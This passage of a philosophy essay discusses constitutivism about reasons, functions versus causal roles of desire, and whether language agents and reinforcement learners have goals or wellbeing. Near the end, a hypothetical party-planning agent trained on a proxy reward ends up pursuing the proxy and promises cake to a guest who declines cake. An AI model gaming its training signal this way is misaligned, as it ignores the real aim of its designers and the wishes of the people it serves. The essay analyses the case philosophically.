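This is 0.25 for behaviour that half succeeds, but only 0.09 for behaviour at either 0.1 or 0.9. So someone who fails almost completely is no more open to criticism than someone who succeeds almost completely. Belief is different, since a false belief is fully a belief and also entirely wrong. Railton makes a related point about people who fall outside the standard altogether. A constitutivist can dismiss them as "not one of us", but Railton calls this "xenophobia, not criticism".

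### If a function is what a thing is for

As Lindeman argued, things can be defective if their functions come from a builder's intention or from past selection. Silverstein doubts that agency has a function of this kind, but grants it for the sake of argument.

The philosopher Philippa Foot held that anyone who understands the word "knife" knows that good knives cut well. Silverstein agrees, but thinks that "good" here means only "does what knives are for". As with the picklock, being good of its kind does not in itself give anyone a reason. A knife made of cotton would be a terrible knife, but that alone gives nobody a reason to use steel, not even a knife-maker. If you need to cut something, you have a reason to choose steel, but the reason comes from your need. A poor rating doesn't imply criticism either, since Silverstein can judge that his wife would be a terrible assassin without finding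 fault with her.

The thirsty woman's case is similar. She usually has a good reason to drink, because she will feel ill if she doesn't and better if she does. This reason doesn't seem to depend on her thirst having a function. Her lightning-made duplicate's thirst has no function on the selection account, but the duplicate seems to have as much reason to drink as she does.

Thomson thought that functions lead directly to claims about what ought to happen. In *Normativity*, she distinguishes evaluatives, such as "this is a good toaster", from directives, which concern what people or things ought to do. She accepts that a toaster ought to toast bread and that the pancreas ought to secrete digestive enzymes. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in MIT News, her reason is that a toaster that didn't toast would be defective. She uses such cases as a model for directives about people.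 *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* (Vaesen 2006) defends a separate kind of normativity for statements about artefacts, against philosophers who would deny that a toaster is subject to any norm.

Silverstein finds Thomson's directives strained, but he allows that the word "normative" has a legitimate use that covers them. He argues that constitutivists want to criticise people for acting wrongly or irrationally, and that a directive about a toaster provides no basis for such criticism.

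This reply seems right about reasons, but Thomson's view still matters for the argument against Lewis. The critic complained that Lewis's theory yields no ought fact about desires, and "a toaster ought to toast" is an ought fact in the sense that an engine ought to start. If thirst has a function, then on Thomson's view a person's thirst ought to move her to drink when nothing prevents it, and Lewis's platitudes do not imply this. Thomson's model is harder to extend to everything people have reason to do. A man in a stuffy room has some reason to open the window, but he would not be a defective human being if he left it shut.

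### If action has an aim

Velleman and Katsafanas avoid the problem of defective actions in another way. In their view, behaviour is an action because a certain aim guides it, and the action succeeds if it achieves that aim. For Velleman the aim is self-understanding. Singh, in *What's in an Aim?*, reports that for Katsafanas it is to pursue ends and overcome resistance in doing so. An action can have such an aim and fail to achieve it, as a chess player can aim at checkmate and lose.

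An aim provides a criterion of success, as it did for the man who meant to ring his sister. But Silverstein argues that this is true only because "success" means achieving one's aim. It doesn't follow that the man had any reason to ring her. Velleman recognises this gap, and says that a criterion of success yields a criterion of correctness for whatever helps or hinders success. Silverstein thinks this step still needs a justification.

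But an aim, as Velleman describes it, is a fact about what causes and controls behaviour. Such a fact can explain why a consideration moves someone without showing that it ought to. Velleman's theory might explain why the woman feels uneasy when she finds herself still in her chair after deciding to get up. She could feel the same unease, though, after deciding to do something foolish and then failing to do it.

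Katsafanas appeals to the principle that "if you have an end, you should strive to fulfill it". Many people would accept this principle, and it would turn aims into reasons. But it is already a claim about what people should do, so a theory that relies on it has not explained where such claims get their authority. Singh thinks Katsafanas may be deriving particular norms from a general norm of rationality, which would be worthwhile but would not provide a foundation for all norms. Even if every agent has the aim, that explains why a standard applies to everyone, but not why it has authority.

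Singh proposes to replace aims with commitments. To believe that the tap works is to commit oneself to the truth of that claim, and this commitment creates reasons, much as a promise may create an obligation. The idea that people can create reasons by an act of will comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, and Singh willingly calls the process a form of conjuring. Even if the proposal works for belief, it does not fit thirst well. The woman didn't commit herself to anything when she became thirsty, and she may wish the feeling would go away.

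### Identifying reasons with something descriptive

Silverstein thinks constitutivists can still succeed if they add a theory of what reasons are. On this theory, reasons for action just are considerations that figure in successful practical reasoning, and practical reasoning succeeds when it achieves its aim. The theory is reductive, meaning it identifies reasons with something we can describe without words such as "reason" or "ought".

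In *Reducing Reasons*, Silverstein (2016) develops the theory first for belief. Reasoning about what to believe is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. Suppose you see water falling past your window and conclude that it is raining. If you also know that the sky is clear and that someone is washing the windows above yours, your reasoning is unsound because it leaves out evidence you have. Silverstein thinks we can describe all this in terms of truth, logic and probability.

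He then extends the account to action. Let A be the aim of practical reasoning, whatever it turns out to be.

1. A fact is a reason for doing something if it is a premise in sound reasoning that ends in doing it.
2. Reasoning that ends in an action is sound if the same premises would soundly support the belief that this action best achieves A.
3. So a reason for an action is evidence that the action will best achieve A, and stronger evidence is a weightier reason.

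Silverstein illustrates this with Jeremy Bentham's view that people always seek pleasure. If pleasure is the aim of practical reasoning, Oprah Winfrey's recommendation of a book is a reason to choose it only if the recommendation is evidence that the book will give more pleasure than the alternatives. The theory also explains how one reason can outweigh another. A promise to meet a friend at the airport may support going there, but learning that you could save lives by staying away defeats that reasoning.

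A causal-role theorist could adopt much of this without mentioning design. Silverstein says that reasoning about belief aims at truth if mechanisms geared to produce true beliefs regulate it. Practical reasoning could have an aim in the same sense. Suppose its aim is the most desirable outcome, as measured by U in Lewis's formula. The thirsty woman values a drink far more than she minds the effort of getting up. The fact that the tap worked this morning is therefore evidence that getting up will have the better outcome, so it is a reason to get up. A notice about a water shut-off is evidence that staying put will have the better outcome, so it is a reason to stay.

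The causal-role theorist still has to explain what "geared to" means. Feedback alone does not determine whether a thermostat is aiming at 20 degrees and missing or aiming at 17 and succeeding. The same problem arises for people, who tend to give too much weight to immediate pleasures when they deliberate. Their reasoning may aim at the most desirable outcome and often miss, or aim at something cruder and usually succeed. Silverstein says that if practical reasoning aims at pleasure, its rules must be "designed" to point people towards pleasant actions. A follower of Lewis would have to explain the aim without using that word, perhaps by identifying it as the simplest aim that fits how people typically reason.

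An appeal to past selection might settle the matter, but perhaps with an unwelcome result. If selection favoured practical reasoning because it helped our ancestors leave descendants, its aim might be to leave descendants. A fertility clinic's shortage of sperm donors would then give every fertile man a strong reason to volunteer. Papineau could answer that the specific function of practical reasoning is something more immediate, such as getting people what they want. But then the design theorist and the causal-role theorist would identify much the same reasons. Most of the explanation comes from identifying reasons with evidence about A, which both theorists can do equally well.

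That identification is also the most controversial part of the theory. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that for any descriptive account of goodness, it remains an open question whether a thing that fits the description is good. Similarly, the woman might agree that getting up would best achieve the aim of her reasoning, and still ask whether she has any reason to do it. Silverstein thinks this objection is much weaker against his account than against other reductive ones, because reasons and reasoning are so closely linked. He describes the objection as the claim that no descriptive property can play all the roles that platitudes about reasons require, such as guiding action and having authority over it. Followers of Lewis can respond to that claim in a familiar way, by treating "reason" as a term that platitudes define, as Jackson and Pettit treat "right", and looking for whatever best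 fits the definition. Their opponents will reply that a property can guide everyone's deliberation and still lack authority.

Another reduction starts with the word "ought". In *Oughts and Ends*, Finlay (2021) treats its predictive use as basic, as when a passenger says that the train ought to be in Hull by now, and interprets it in terms of probability. Instrumental claims are then predictions with an end attached. "The woman ought to go to the tap in order to get a drink" means, roughly, that she is likely to go to the tap, given that she gets a drink. Lewis could accept this, since it requires only probabilities and a possible outcome. But it is also true that she ought to stay in her chair in order to remain thirsty. Finlay extends the theory to claims that mention no end, and a critic who wants reasons will look there for an explanation of why getting a drink is the end that counts.

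### Functions without norms of belief

Papineau accepts that beliefs and desires have selected functions, but denies that these functions determine what anyone ought to do. Selection favoured certain hormones because they make people aggressive in competitive situations, but it does not follow that people ought to be aggressive. Similarly, he argues, the function of beliefs is to carry information that helps desires select successful actions, but no special norm requires people to believe only what is true.

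Papineau admits that a norm of true belief would make sense if stated carefully. "You ought to believe p if and only if p is true" would absurdly require everyone to believe every truth. "You may believe p if and only if p is true" forbids false beliefs without requiring omniscience. But he objects that nothing supports this norm when a false belief does no harm. A doctor has a moral duty to find out which treatments work, and a football fan has a personal interest in knowing when the matches are. But Papineau thinks people do nothing wrong by having a false belief about how many blades of grass are on his lawn, if they keep it to themselves and never act on it.

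Papineau also describes John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels well and assumes he is healthy, so he never takes the test and avoids a great deal of distress. If his mistake makes no practical difference to anybody, Papineau sees nothing wrong with it. A philosopher who believes in a special norm of truth has to weigh John's error against the distress it spares him, and explain how much unhappiness would be worth accepting to avoid the error. Papineau doubts that this question has a sensible answer.

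Papineau accepts the obvious reply that John's belief is unjustified, but he compares this verdict to calling a chess move the best one on the board. Moving your queen may be the best move even if you have no interest in winning and winning might badly upset your opponent, but it does not follow that you ought to make it. He thinks words such as "unjustified" also presuppose that avoiding error is valuable in the case at hand, which it usually is.

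Papineau grants, for the sake of argument, that people can't help matching their beliefs to the evidence they have. He compares this to blinking, which evolution has made automatic when an object flies towards the eye. If the object can't hurt you and you would win a valuable bet by keeping your eyes open, you will still blink, but you have no reason to. He also imagines a community of "schmelievers", whose states track the truth and guide action as beliefs do, but who recognise no general requirement to avoid falsehood. They can take care to get the truth when it matters to them, so it is hard to say what they are missing.

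Papineau's argument about reasons is persuasive, but it leaves open whether design provides some other standard. He can still say that a belief has failed to carry accurate information, as a doctor can say that a reflex has failed, and hold that whether the failure matters depends on other values. If the thirsty woman wrongly believes that the tap is dry, her mistake matters because it keeps her thirsty.

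### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's "shmagency" objection (2006) extends the worry to every theory that derives reasons from agency. He imagines a shmagent, a being that is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever aim or function the constitutivist thinks is essential to agency. When told that it is not really acting, the shmagent replies that it is happy without action and asks why it should be an agent. Enoch thinks that the standards of agency have no authority unless there is already a reason to be an agent, and that a constitutivist cannot take that reason for granted. Paakkunainen's *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (2018) illustrates this with a game of stealing food from children. The rules may settle who is good at the game, but they give nobody a reason to steal, even if the players cannot stop.

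Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from a game in two ways. First, it has a wider scope than any other activity, since playing chess, keeping a promise and deciding to give up chess are all exercises of agency. Second, we can ask whether to play chess without playing it, but we exercise agency whenever we ask for reasons and weigh them, even if the question is whether to remain agents. Someone who considers ending her life is still looking for a good enough reason to do it. Beings that are truly indifferent to agency may exist, but Ferrero thinks they can't challenge constitutivism in an argument. If one of them produced the sounds of Enoch's question, it would be like a parrot taught to recite it.

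Ferrero's reply may show that nobody can ask the question from outside agency, but it leaves open whether the question is a good one. Enoch compares the person who asks it to a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers. She is inconsistent, but other philosophers still have to worry about her argument if it is sound. Paakkunainen also doubts that only agents can ask for reasons to be an agent, since a being that never acts might take a purely theoretical interest in whether there are any. In the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, Ferrero acknowledges that defending constitutivism in this way does not yet explain how agency gives anyone reasons.

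Paakkunainen argues instead that constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent. Objects may be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, without some further red thing explaining their redness. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why certain considerations are reasons, even if there is no further reason to be an agent. When Enoch demands a reason to be an agent, he assumes that agency is like chess in this respect, which constitutivists deny.

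This seems to be a good answer to the demand for a prior reason, but constitutivists still face the problem that Silverstein raised, which is to say how an aim or a function makes something a reason. Paakkunainen sketches a solution like Silverstein's, on which reasons are what good deliberation takes into account, and deliberation may be good without qualification when it is good by the standards of agency. This can't be true of the standards of every kind, because a good jewel thief gives great weight to the guards' routine and none to the owner's rights. Constitutivists would therefore need an independently plausible account of agency whose standards match our considered judgements about reasons. The match would prove nothing if they had built those judgements into the account.

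### Which standard did the critics want?

Philosophers often distinguish formal norms from robust or authoritative ones. The rules of chess, a standard example of formal norms, determine which moves are correct but not whether anyone has reason to follow them. *Defining Normativity* (2025) examines this distinction as one of several that may lead philosophers to talk past each other when they call something normative.

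Thomson's directives about toasters and Millikan's biological norms concern whether a thing does what its kind is for. A critic of Lewis who wants only a standard of this sort may be satisfied with an appeal to design. Past selection can explain why a mechanism that leaves a thirsty woman in her chair has malfunctioned, even if everyone's mechanism does the same. Lewis's theory can't explain this without drawing on biology. Papineau also appeals to functions of this kind, although he would rather not call them normative.

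Korsgaard, Velleman, Katsafanas and Smith want standards that give people reasons. Adding a selected function to a causal role isn't enough for this, because someone can know what her thirst does and what it is for and still ask why she should act on it. They can adopt a reductive theory like Silverstein's, which a follower of Lewis could also adopt, or they can accept that some reasons do not come from the nature of desire or agency. Ordinary explanations of why the woman should get up tend to appeal to reasons of this second kind, such as that she will have a headache by evening if she doesn't drink, and that headaches are bad.

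## Which states of a system count as its goals?

Whether a state is one of a system's goals is a separate question from whether something is wrong with the system when it does not reach that goal. A heart in ventricular fibrillation is malfunctioning, but it never wanted to pump blood. When a farmer wants rain and the week is dry, his desire goes unsatisfied without anything having gone wrong in him. The argument against Lewis can conflate the two questions, because a theory might adequately explain what makes a state a desire without explaining when a desire is defective.

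In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) treats having a function and having a goal as two different ways of being subject to norms, by which he means only non-arbitrary standards of success. A part such as a heart can have a function, whereas a goal belongs to a whole system that interacts with its surroundings. The thirsty woman has goals and has parts with functions, while a glacier has neither. Her lightning-made duplicate is a harder case. A causal-role theorist can say that it has goals without functions, but Butlin holds that goals, like functions, require a history.

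### What each account asks of a goal

On the causal-role account, a state is the goal that p if it combines with the system's beliefs to make the system do what it believes will bring about p. The system therefore also needs states that play the role of belief, which a thermostat arguably lacks. On the design account, a state is the goal that p if its function is to bring about p, whether that function comes from a maker or from past selection. On the regulation account, a state is the goal that p if it specifies p and the system currently detects and corrects departures from p. A thermostat has a goal on this account unless the theorist requires more than feedback.

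Only the design account supplies a standard for evaluating the system as well as a goal. The other two accounts can imply that a system has not reached its goal yet, but not that it has thereby failed to meet a standard.

An observer can test whether a system has goals by trying to explain its behaviour in terms of them. Daniel Dennett went further and defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, prefers to treat the success of such explanations as evidence that a system has goals, not as what makes it have them. He compares this to gravity, which we have reason to think is real because explanations that cite it work well.

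List defines a desire as a representation of a target state, or as a ranking of such states. For a system to control its actions, its mental states must also make a difference to them. A mental state makes a difference to an action if the system would not perform the action without that state, and would still perform it with that state in other similar circumstances.

### A party in Smallville

A language agent is a program that stores plans and observations as sentences and uses a large language model, a neural network that generates text, to act on them. In 2023 the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a group of these agents and placed them in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent works as follows:

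1. It records what it observes, in English, in a file called its memory stream.
2. The language model rates how important the memories are and picks out those relevant to the agent's situation.
3. The model draws more general conclusions from them, for example about the agent's relationships and values.
4. The model writes a plan for the day and revises it when something unexpected happens.

One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited other residents, asked them what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans.

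Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that almost every theory they consider allows such agents to have beliefs and desires. Applied to desire, the theories come out roughly like this:

| Theory | What wanting p requires | Can a language agent want things? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | a disposition to act in ways that would bring about p if one's beliefs were true | yes |
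| Interpretationism | behaviour that makes sense as the behaviour of a rational agent who wants p | yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | dispositions to have conscious experiences as well as to act | a borderline case at most, unless it can be conscious |
| The hedonic theory of desire | a disposition to feel pleasure when it seems that p | no, unless it can be conscious |
| Representationalism | an inner representation of p with the right causal powers | yes |
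| Putnam's functionalism | the right place in the Turing machine that describes the system | possibly |
| Psychofunctionalism | the role that scientific psychology assigns to desire in humans | perhaps not |
| Lewis's theory | the role that the platitudes assign to desire | apparently yes |

Representationalism is unusually simple to apply to language agents. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs must be states that can be true or false, that desires must be states that can be satisfied or unsatisfied, and that both must have causal powers and largely obey the generalizations of commonsense psychology. In a language agent, these states are sentences in a file that anyone can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the agent's language of thought is English, whereas philosophers have long argued about whether people think in an inner language.

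They reach this verdict on Lewis's theory because the sentences are "designed to function in accordance with the platitudes of folk psychology". Lewis's theory does not require design. The programmers' intentions explain how the sentences came to play the roles of belief and desire, but on his theory the sentences would be beliefs and desires even if they had come to play those roles by accident.

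The party sentence also seems to pass List's test. If someone deleted the sentence before the agent made its plans, the invitations would presumably stop. If a neighbour were out when the agent called, the agent would probably still try to invite her.

A design theorist can reach the same conclusion for a different reason. The programmers built the planning software to bring about whatever the agent's desire sentences describe, so the software has what Millikan calls a relational function. The sentence about the party thereby acquires the function of bringing about a party. Its content is easier to explain than that of a person's new desire to visit Paris, because English speakers have already given the word "party" its meaning. The regulation account also supports this conclusion, to the extent that the agent revises its plans when something gets in the way of the party.

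The accounts disagree about systems that have broken. Suppose a programming error makes one agent's software skip the party sentence whenever it draws up a plan. The sentence stays in the file, but the agent invites nobody. Lewis could treat this agent like his defective calculator. He could say that it wants a party but does nothing about it, because sentences of this kind lead other agents in Smallville to act. The design theorist adds that the software is malfunctioning. On the regulation account, the agent does not have the goal, because nothing in it responds to the lack of a party.

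### From desires to wellbeing

If language agents have desires, their lives may go well or badly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini examine three theories of wellbeing. On the first, wellbeing is getting what one wants, so an agent that wants a party is better off when the party happens. On the second, wellbeing is having certain goods, such as knowledge and achievement, and language agents seem able to have some of them. On the third, wellbeing is pleasure, which language agents probably lack if pleasure is a distinctive feeling, but might have if pleasure is wanting one's present experience.

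One common objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a being without consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents may be conscious on some theories, and that the requirement is doubtful. In their view, a person's life can improve while she is asleep and unconscious, if something she wants comes about. They also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then give it a single unchanging experience of a plain white field. If satisfying the being's desires did not improve its wellbeing before, they argue, it is hard to see how adding this experience could change that.

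Another worry is that their view grants desires too freely, for example to marionettes. They answer that a marionette lacks desires because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. Smallville's programmers had no thoughts about the party planner's particular invitations, so this reasoning does not rule out the party planner having desires.

The philosopher Chris Heathwood thinks that getting what one wants contributes to wellbeing only if one is genuinely attracted to it, not just disposed to pursue it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as genuinely attracted when it reaches an action by reasoning from its basic goals, and not when something hijacks the process, as a drug does in addiction. If so, a causal role could be enough to make a state a desire, but whether satisfying it benefits the agent would depend on a standard, namely whether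 the process that produced it was working normally.

They think their argument is not conclusive but makes it reasonable to assign a significant probability to the view that some existing AI systems have wellbeing. They therefore recommend extreme caution, and think it would be wrong to lower such a system's wellbeing without an offsetting benefit.

### Are the desires stable enough?

A language model without the surrounding software is a harder case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that its desires are stable enough for it to count as an agent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) finds strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leaves open whether they have beliefs and desires.

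The best evidence that AI systems have goals comes from agents that write software. They break a large task into smaller ones, test their code, and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what the agent wants and what it believes about the code. But Goldstein and Levinstein list several complications. A user's instructions set the agent's goals, and the agents they discuss start each session with no memory of earlier ones. The agent's original training, later adjustments, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request also shape its behaviour at the same time, so what looks like a single set of goals may be several competing tendencies.

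On a causal-role account, a state can count as a system's goal even if a user supplied it. Similarly, an employee can want to finish a report because her manager asked for it, and people don't choose to be thirsty. A lack of memory between sessions limits how long a goal can last, but it doesn't show that the system has no goal during a session.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does. A person's goal normally stays the same while she tries different ways to achieve it. A supposed goal that changes whenever somebody rephrases a question explains very little.

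They suggest two replies. Each session might involve a different agent, so that one wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. The second reply needs a test, since almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody. A good test would be to find cases in which the model can tell that a different answer would please the user more, and check which answer it gives. The party planner has a better claim to a stable goal, because its software stores the same sentence from day to day. But that sentence affects the agent's behaviour only through the language model, so the goal is only as stable as the model's response to it.

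### Learning from consequences

Butlin argues that even perfectly stable dispositions are not enough for a goal, because how the system acquired them also matters. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that, roughly, a system acts when it has learned to respond to a feature of its surroundings through an inner state that correlates with that feature. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets meets this condition, but so does AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet assigns a category to a photograph, receives the correct answer and adjusts its connections. It has the function of classifying photographs, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything.

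Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet never had to learn from the consequences of its guesses, because a guess about one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. Reinforcement learning is different. The system's outputs change its situation, and the feedback is a numerical reward that does not reveal which output would have been correct. The system therefore has to learn which steps lead to rewards later. One common method keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow each action, and corrects it using this error:

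error = R + γ × Q(best next action) − Q(action just taken)

Here R is the immediate reward, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. For example, a simple program might learn to hold parties with γ set at 0.9. All its estimates start at 0, and it adds half of each error to the estimate. It first sends invitations, which earn nothing, and then holds the party, which earns 10 and ends the round. The error for holding the party is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so that estimate rises to 5. The next time the program sends invitations, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for sending them rises to 2.25. The program comes to send invitations because of what they lead to, which, according to Butlin, is what it takes to have a goal.

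Engineers could record what the program does in every situation, then train a second program to copy it, the way they train AlexNet. The two would send the same invitations on the same occasions, but Butlin thinks only the original has a goal. Butlin's reason is that the original sends invitations because they led to parties, while the copy sends them because the original did. The reason cannot be that only the original can continue to learn, because Butlin thinks a system remains an agent even if engineers stop it from learning. The programs' histories really do differ, but that difference does not affect what either will do next, so someone who attributes goals to predict behaviour has no reason to treat them differently.

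Language models first learn to predict the next word of existing texts, and during this training their predictions do not affect the text they are given next. Butlin therefore denies that a model with no other training is an agent. But a chatbot could use such a model to predict how a person would respond to various remarks, evaluate the predicted responses, and choose a remark accordingly. The party planner resembles this chatbot because its plans are aimed at a party, although its makers did not train it on the results of its own plans. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) says this arguably makes their behaviour more coherently goal-directed.

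### Where an artificial system's functions come from

A design theorist who attributes functions to an artificial system has to say where they come from. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, face this problem when they ask what makes an internal state of a lending program count as judging that an applicant is high risk. They suggest that it is the state's function, and list three possible sources for it:

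- The function may come from what the designers intended.
- It may come from whatever is the equivalent of survival for the system. For a lending program, this might be whatever keeps the bank using it.
- It may belong to the humans and the system together, so that the program's function depends on what the bank and the program do as a whole.

They suggest choosing whichever of these options gives the people who interpret the system the most knowledge. This is a reasonable way to decide what a program's outputs mean. But using it to identify the program's goals may lead back to causal roles, since people often learn most from attributing the goal that best predicts what the system will do.

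Cappelen and Dever also describe a case in which it becomes unclear whether a lending program's goal is to find likely defaults or costly ones. A programmer first trains it on old loans to predict which applicants will default. Since some defaults cost more than others, she then scores it by how much money its mistakes lose. Suppose one loan of £1,000 has a 30 per cent chance of default and another of £200,000 has a 5 per cent chance. If a default loses the whole sum, the expected losses are £300 and £10,000. A program that ranks loans by their chance of default will put the small loan first, while one that ranks them by expected loss will put the large one first. After the change in scoring, the program may predict defaults less accurately, but that counts as a mistake only if its goal is still to predict defaults.

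Finally, she lets the program experiment, with the state of the bank's finances as its only feedback. Profits rise, but she no longer knows what the program looks for in an application. She could say it looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances. Cappelen and Dever object that this confuses what the program detects with why it detects it. If a human adviser gave the same answer, the bank would think he was keeping his method to himself.

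### An agent that promises cake

The same thing can happen to a goal. Suppose a firm sells a language agent that plans parties. Its designers want the guests to enjoy themselves, but enjoyment is hard to measure, so in training they reward the agent for each guest who accepts an invitation. Nearly everyone who accepts during training has read a message promising cake. The agent ends up with an internal state that makes it do whatever will get people to read about cake. If an email bounces, the agent sends a text message, and once a guest has read about the cake, it moves on to the next guest. When a guest says he will come only if there is no cake, the agent promises him cake anyway, and he declines.

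A causal-role theorist cannot identify the agent's goal from this episode alone. Perhaps the agent wants guests to accept and wrongly believes that promising cake always helps. To find out, the designers could add to its memory that cake will put this guest off, and check that it now predicts that he will refuse if promised cake. If it then stops mentioning cake to him, it wants acceptances. If it still promises him cake, it wants people to read about cake.

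Suppose the agent does promise him cake. On the version of the design account that appeals to the designers' intentions, the agent's goal is still an enjoyable party. If training counts as a kind of selection, as Butlin thinks it can, the state has the function of getting guests to accept, because training preserved it for having that effect. Millikan's verdict on the kimu rests on similar reasoning. On the regulation account, the goal is for someone to read the message about cake, because the agent corrects its behaviour until that happens. But if the agent keeps learning after the sale, refusals may gradually weaken the state itself, and the theorist has to decide which of these two correction processes sets the goal.

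In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define a goal as a ranking of possible courses of experience. They observe that in learning experiments, a subject's preferences may not match the reward the experimenter provides.

The accounts also differ on whether anything has gone wrong. The agent achieved the goal that the causal-role theorist attributes to it, because the guest read about the cake. The designers can still call the agent defective, because it does not do what they built it to do. If training gave the state the function of winning acceptances, the state has not performed that function either.

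This case seems to favour the compromise that causal roles determine what a system desires and functions determine when it malfunctions. The designers can then say that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. If its goal were whatever they intended, they would have to say that it was trying to give an enjoyable party but doing it badly. The obvious remedy would be to give it better information about what guests like, but it already knows that this guest dislikes cake. A design theorist can accept these facts about the agent's behaviour and still reserve the word "goal" for its function, but then needs another word for what the designers have to change.
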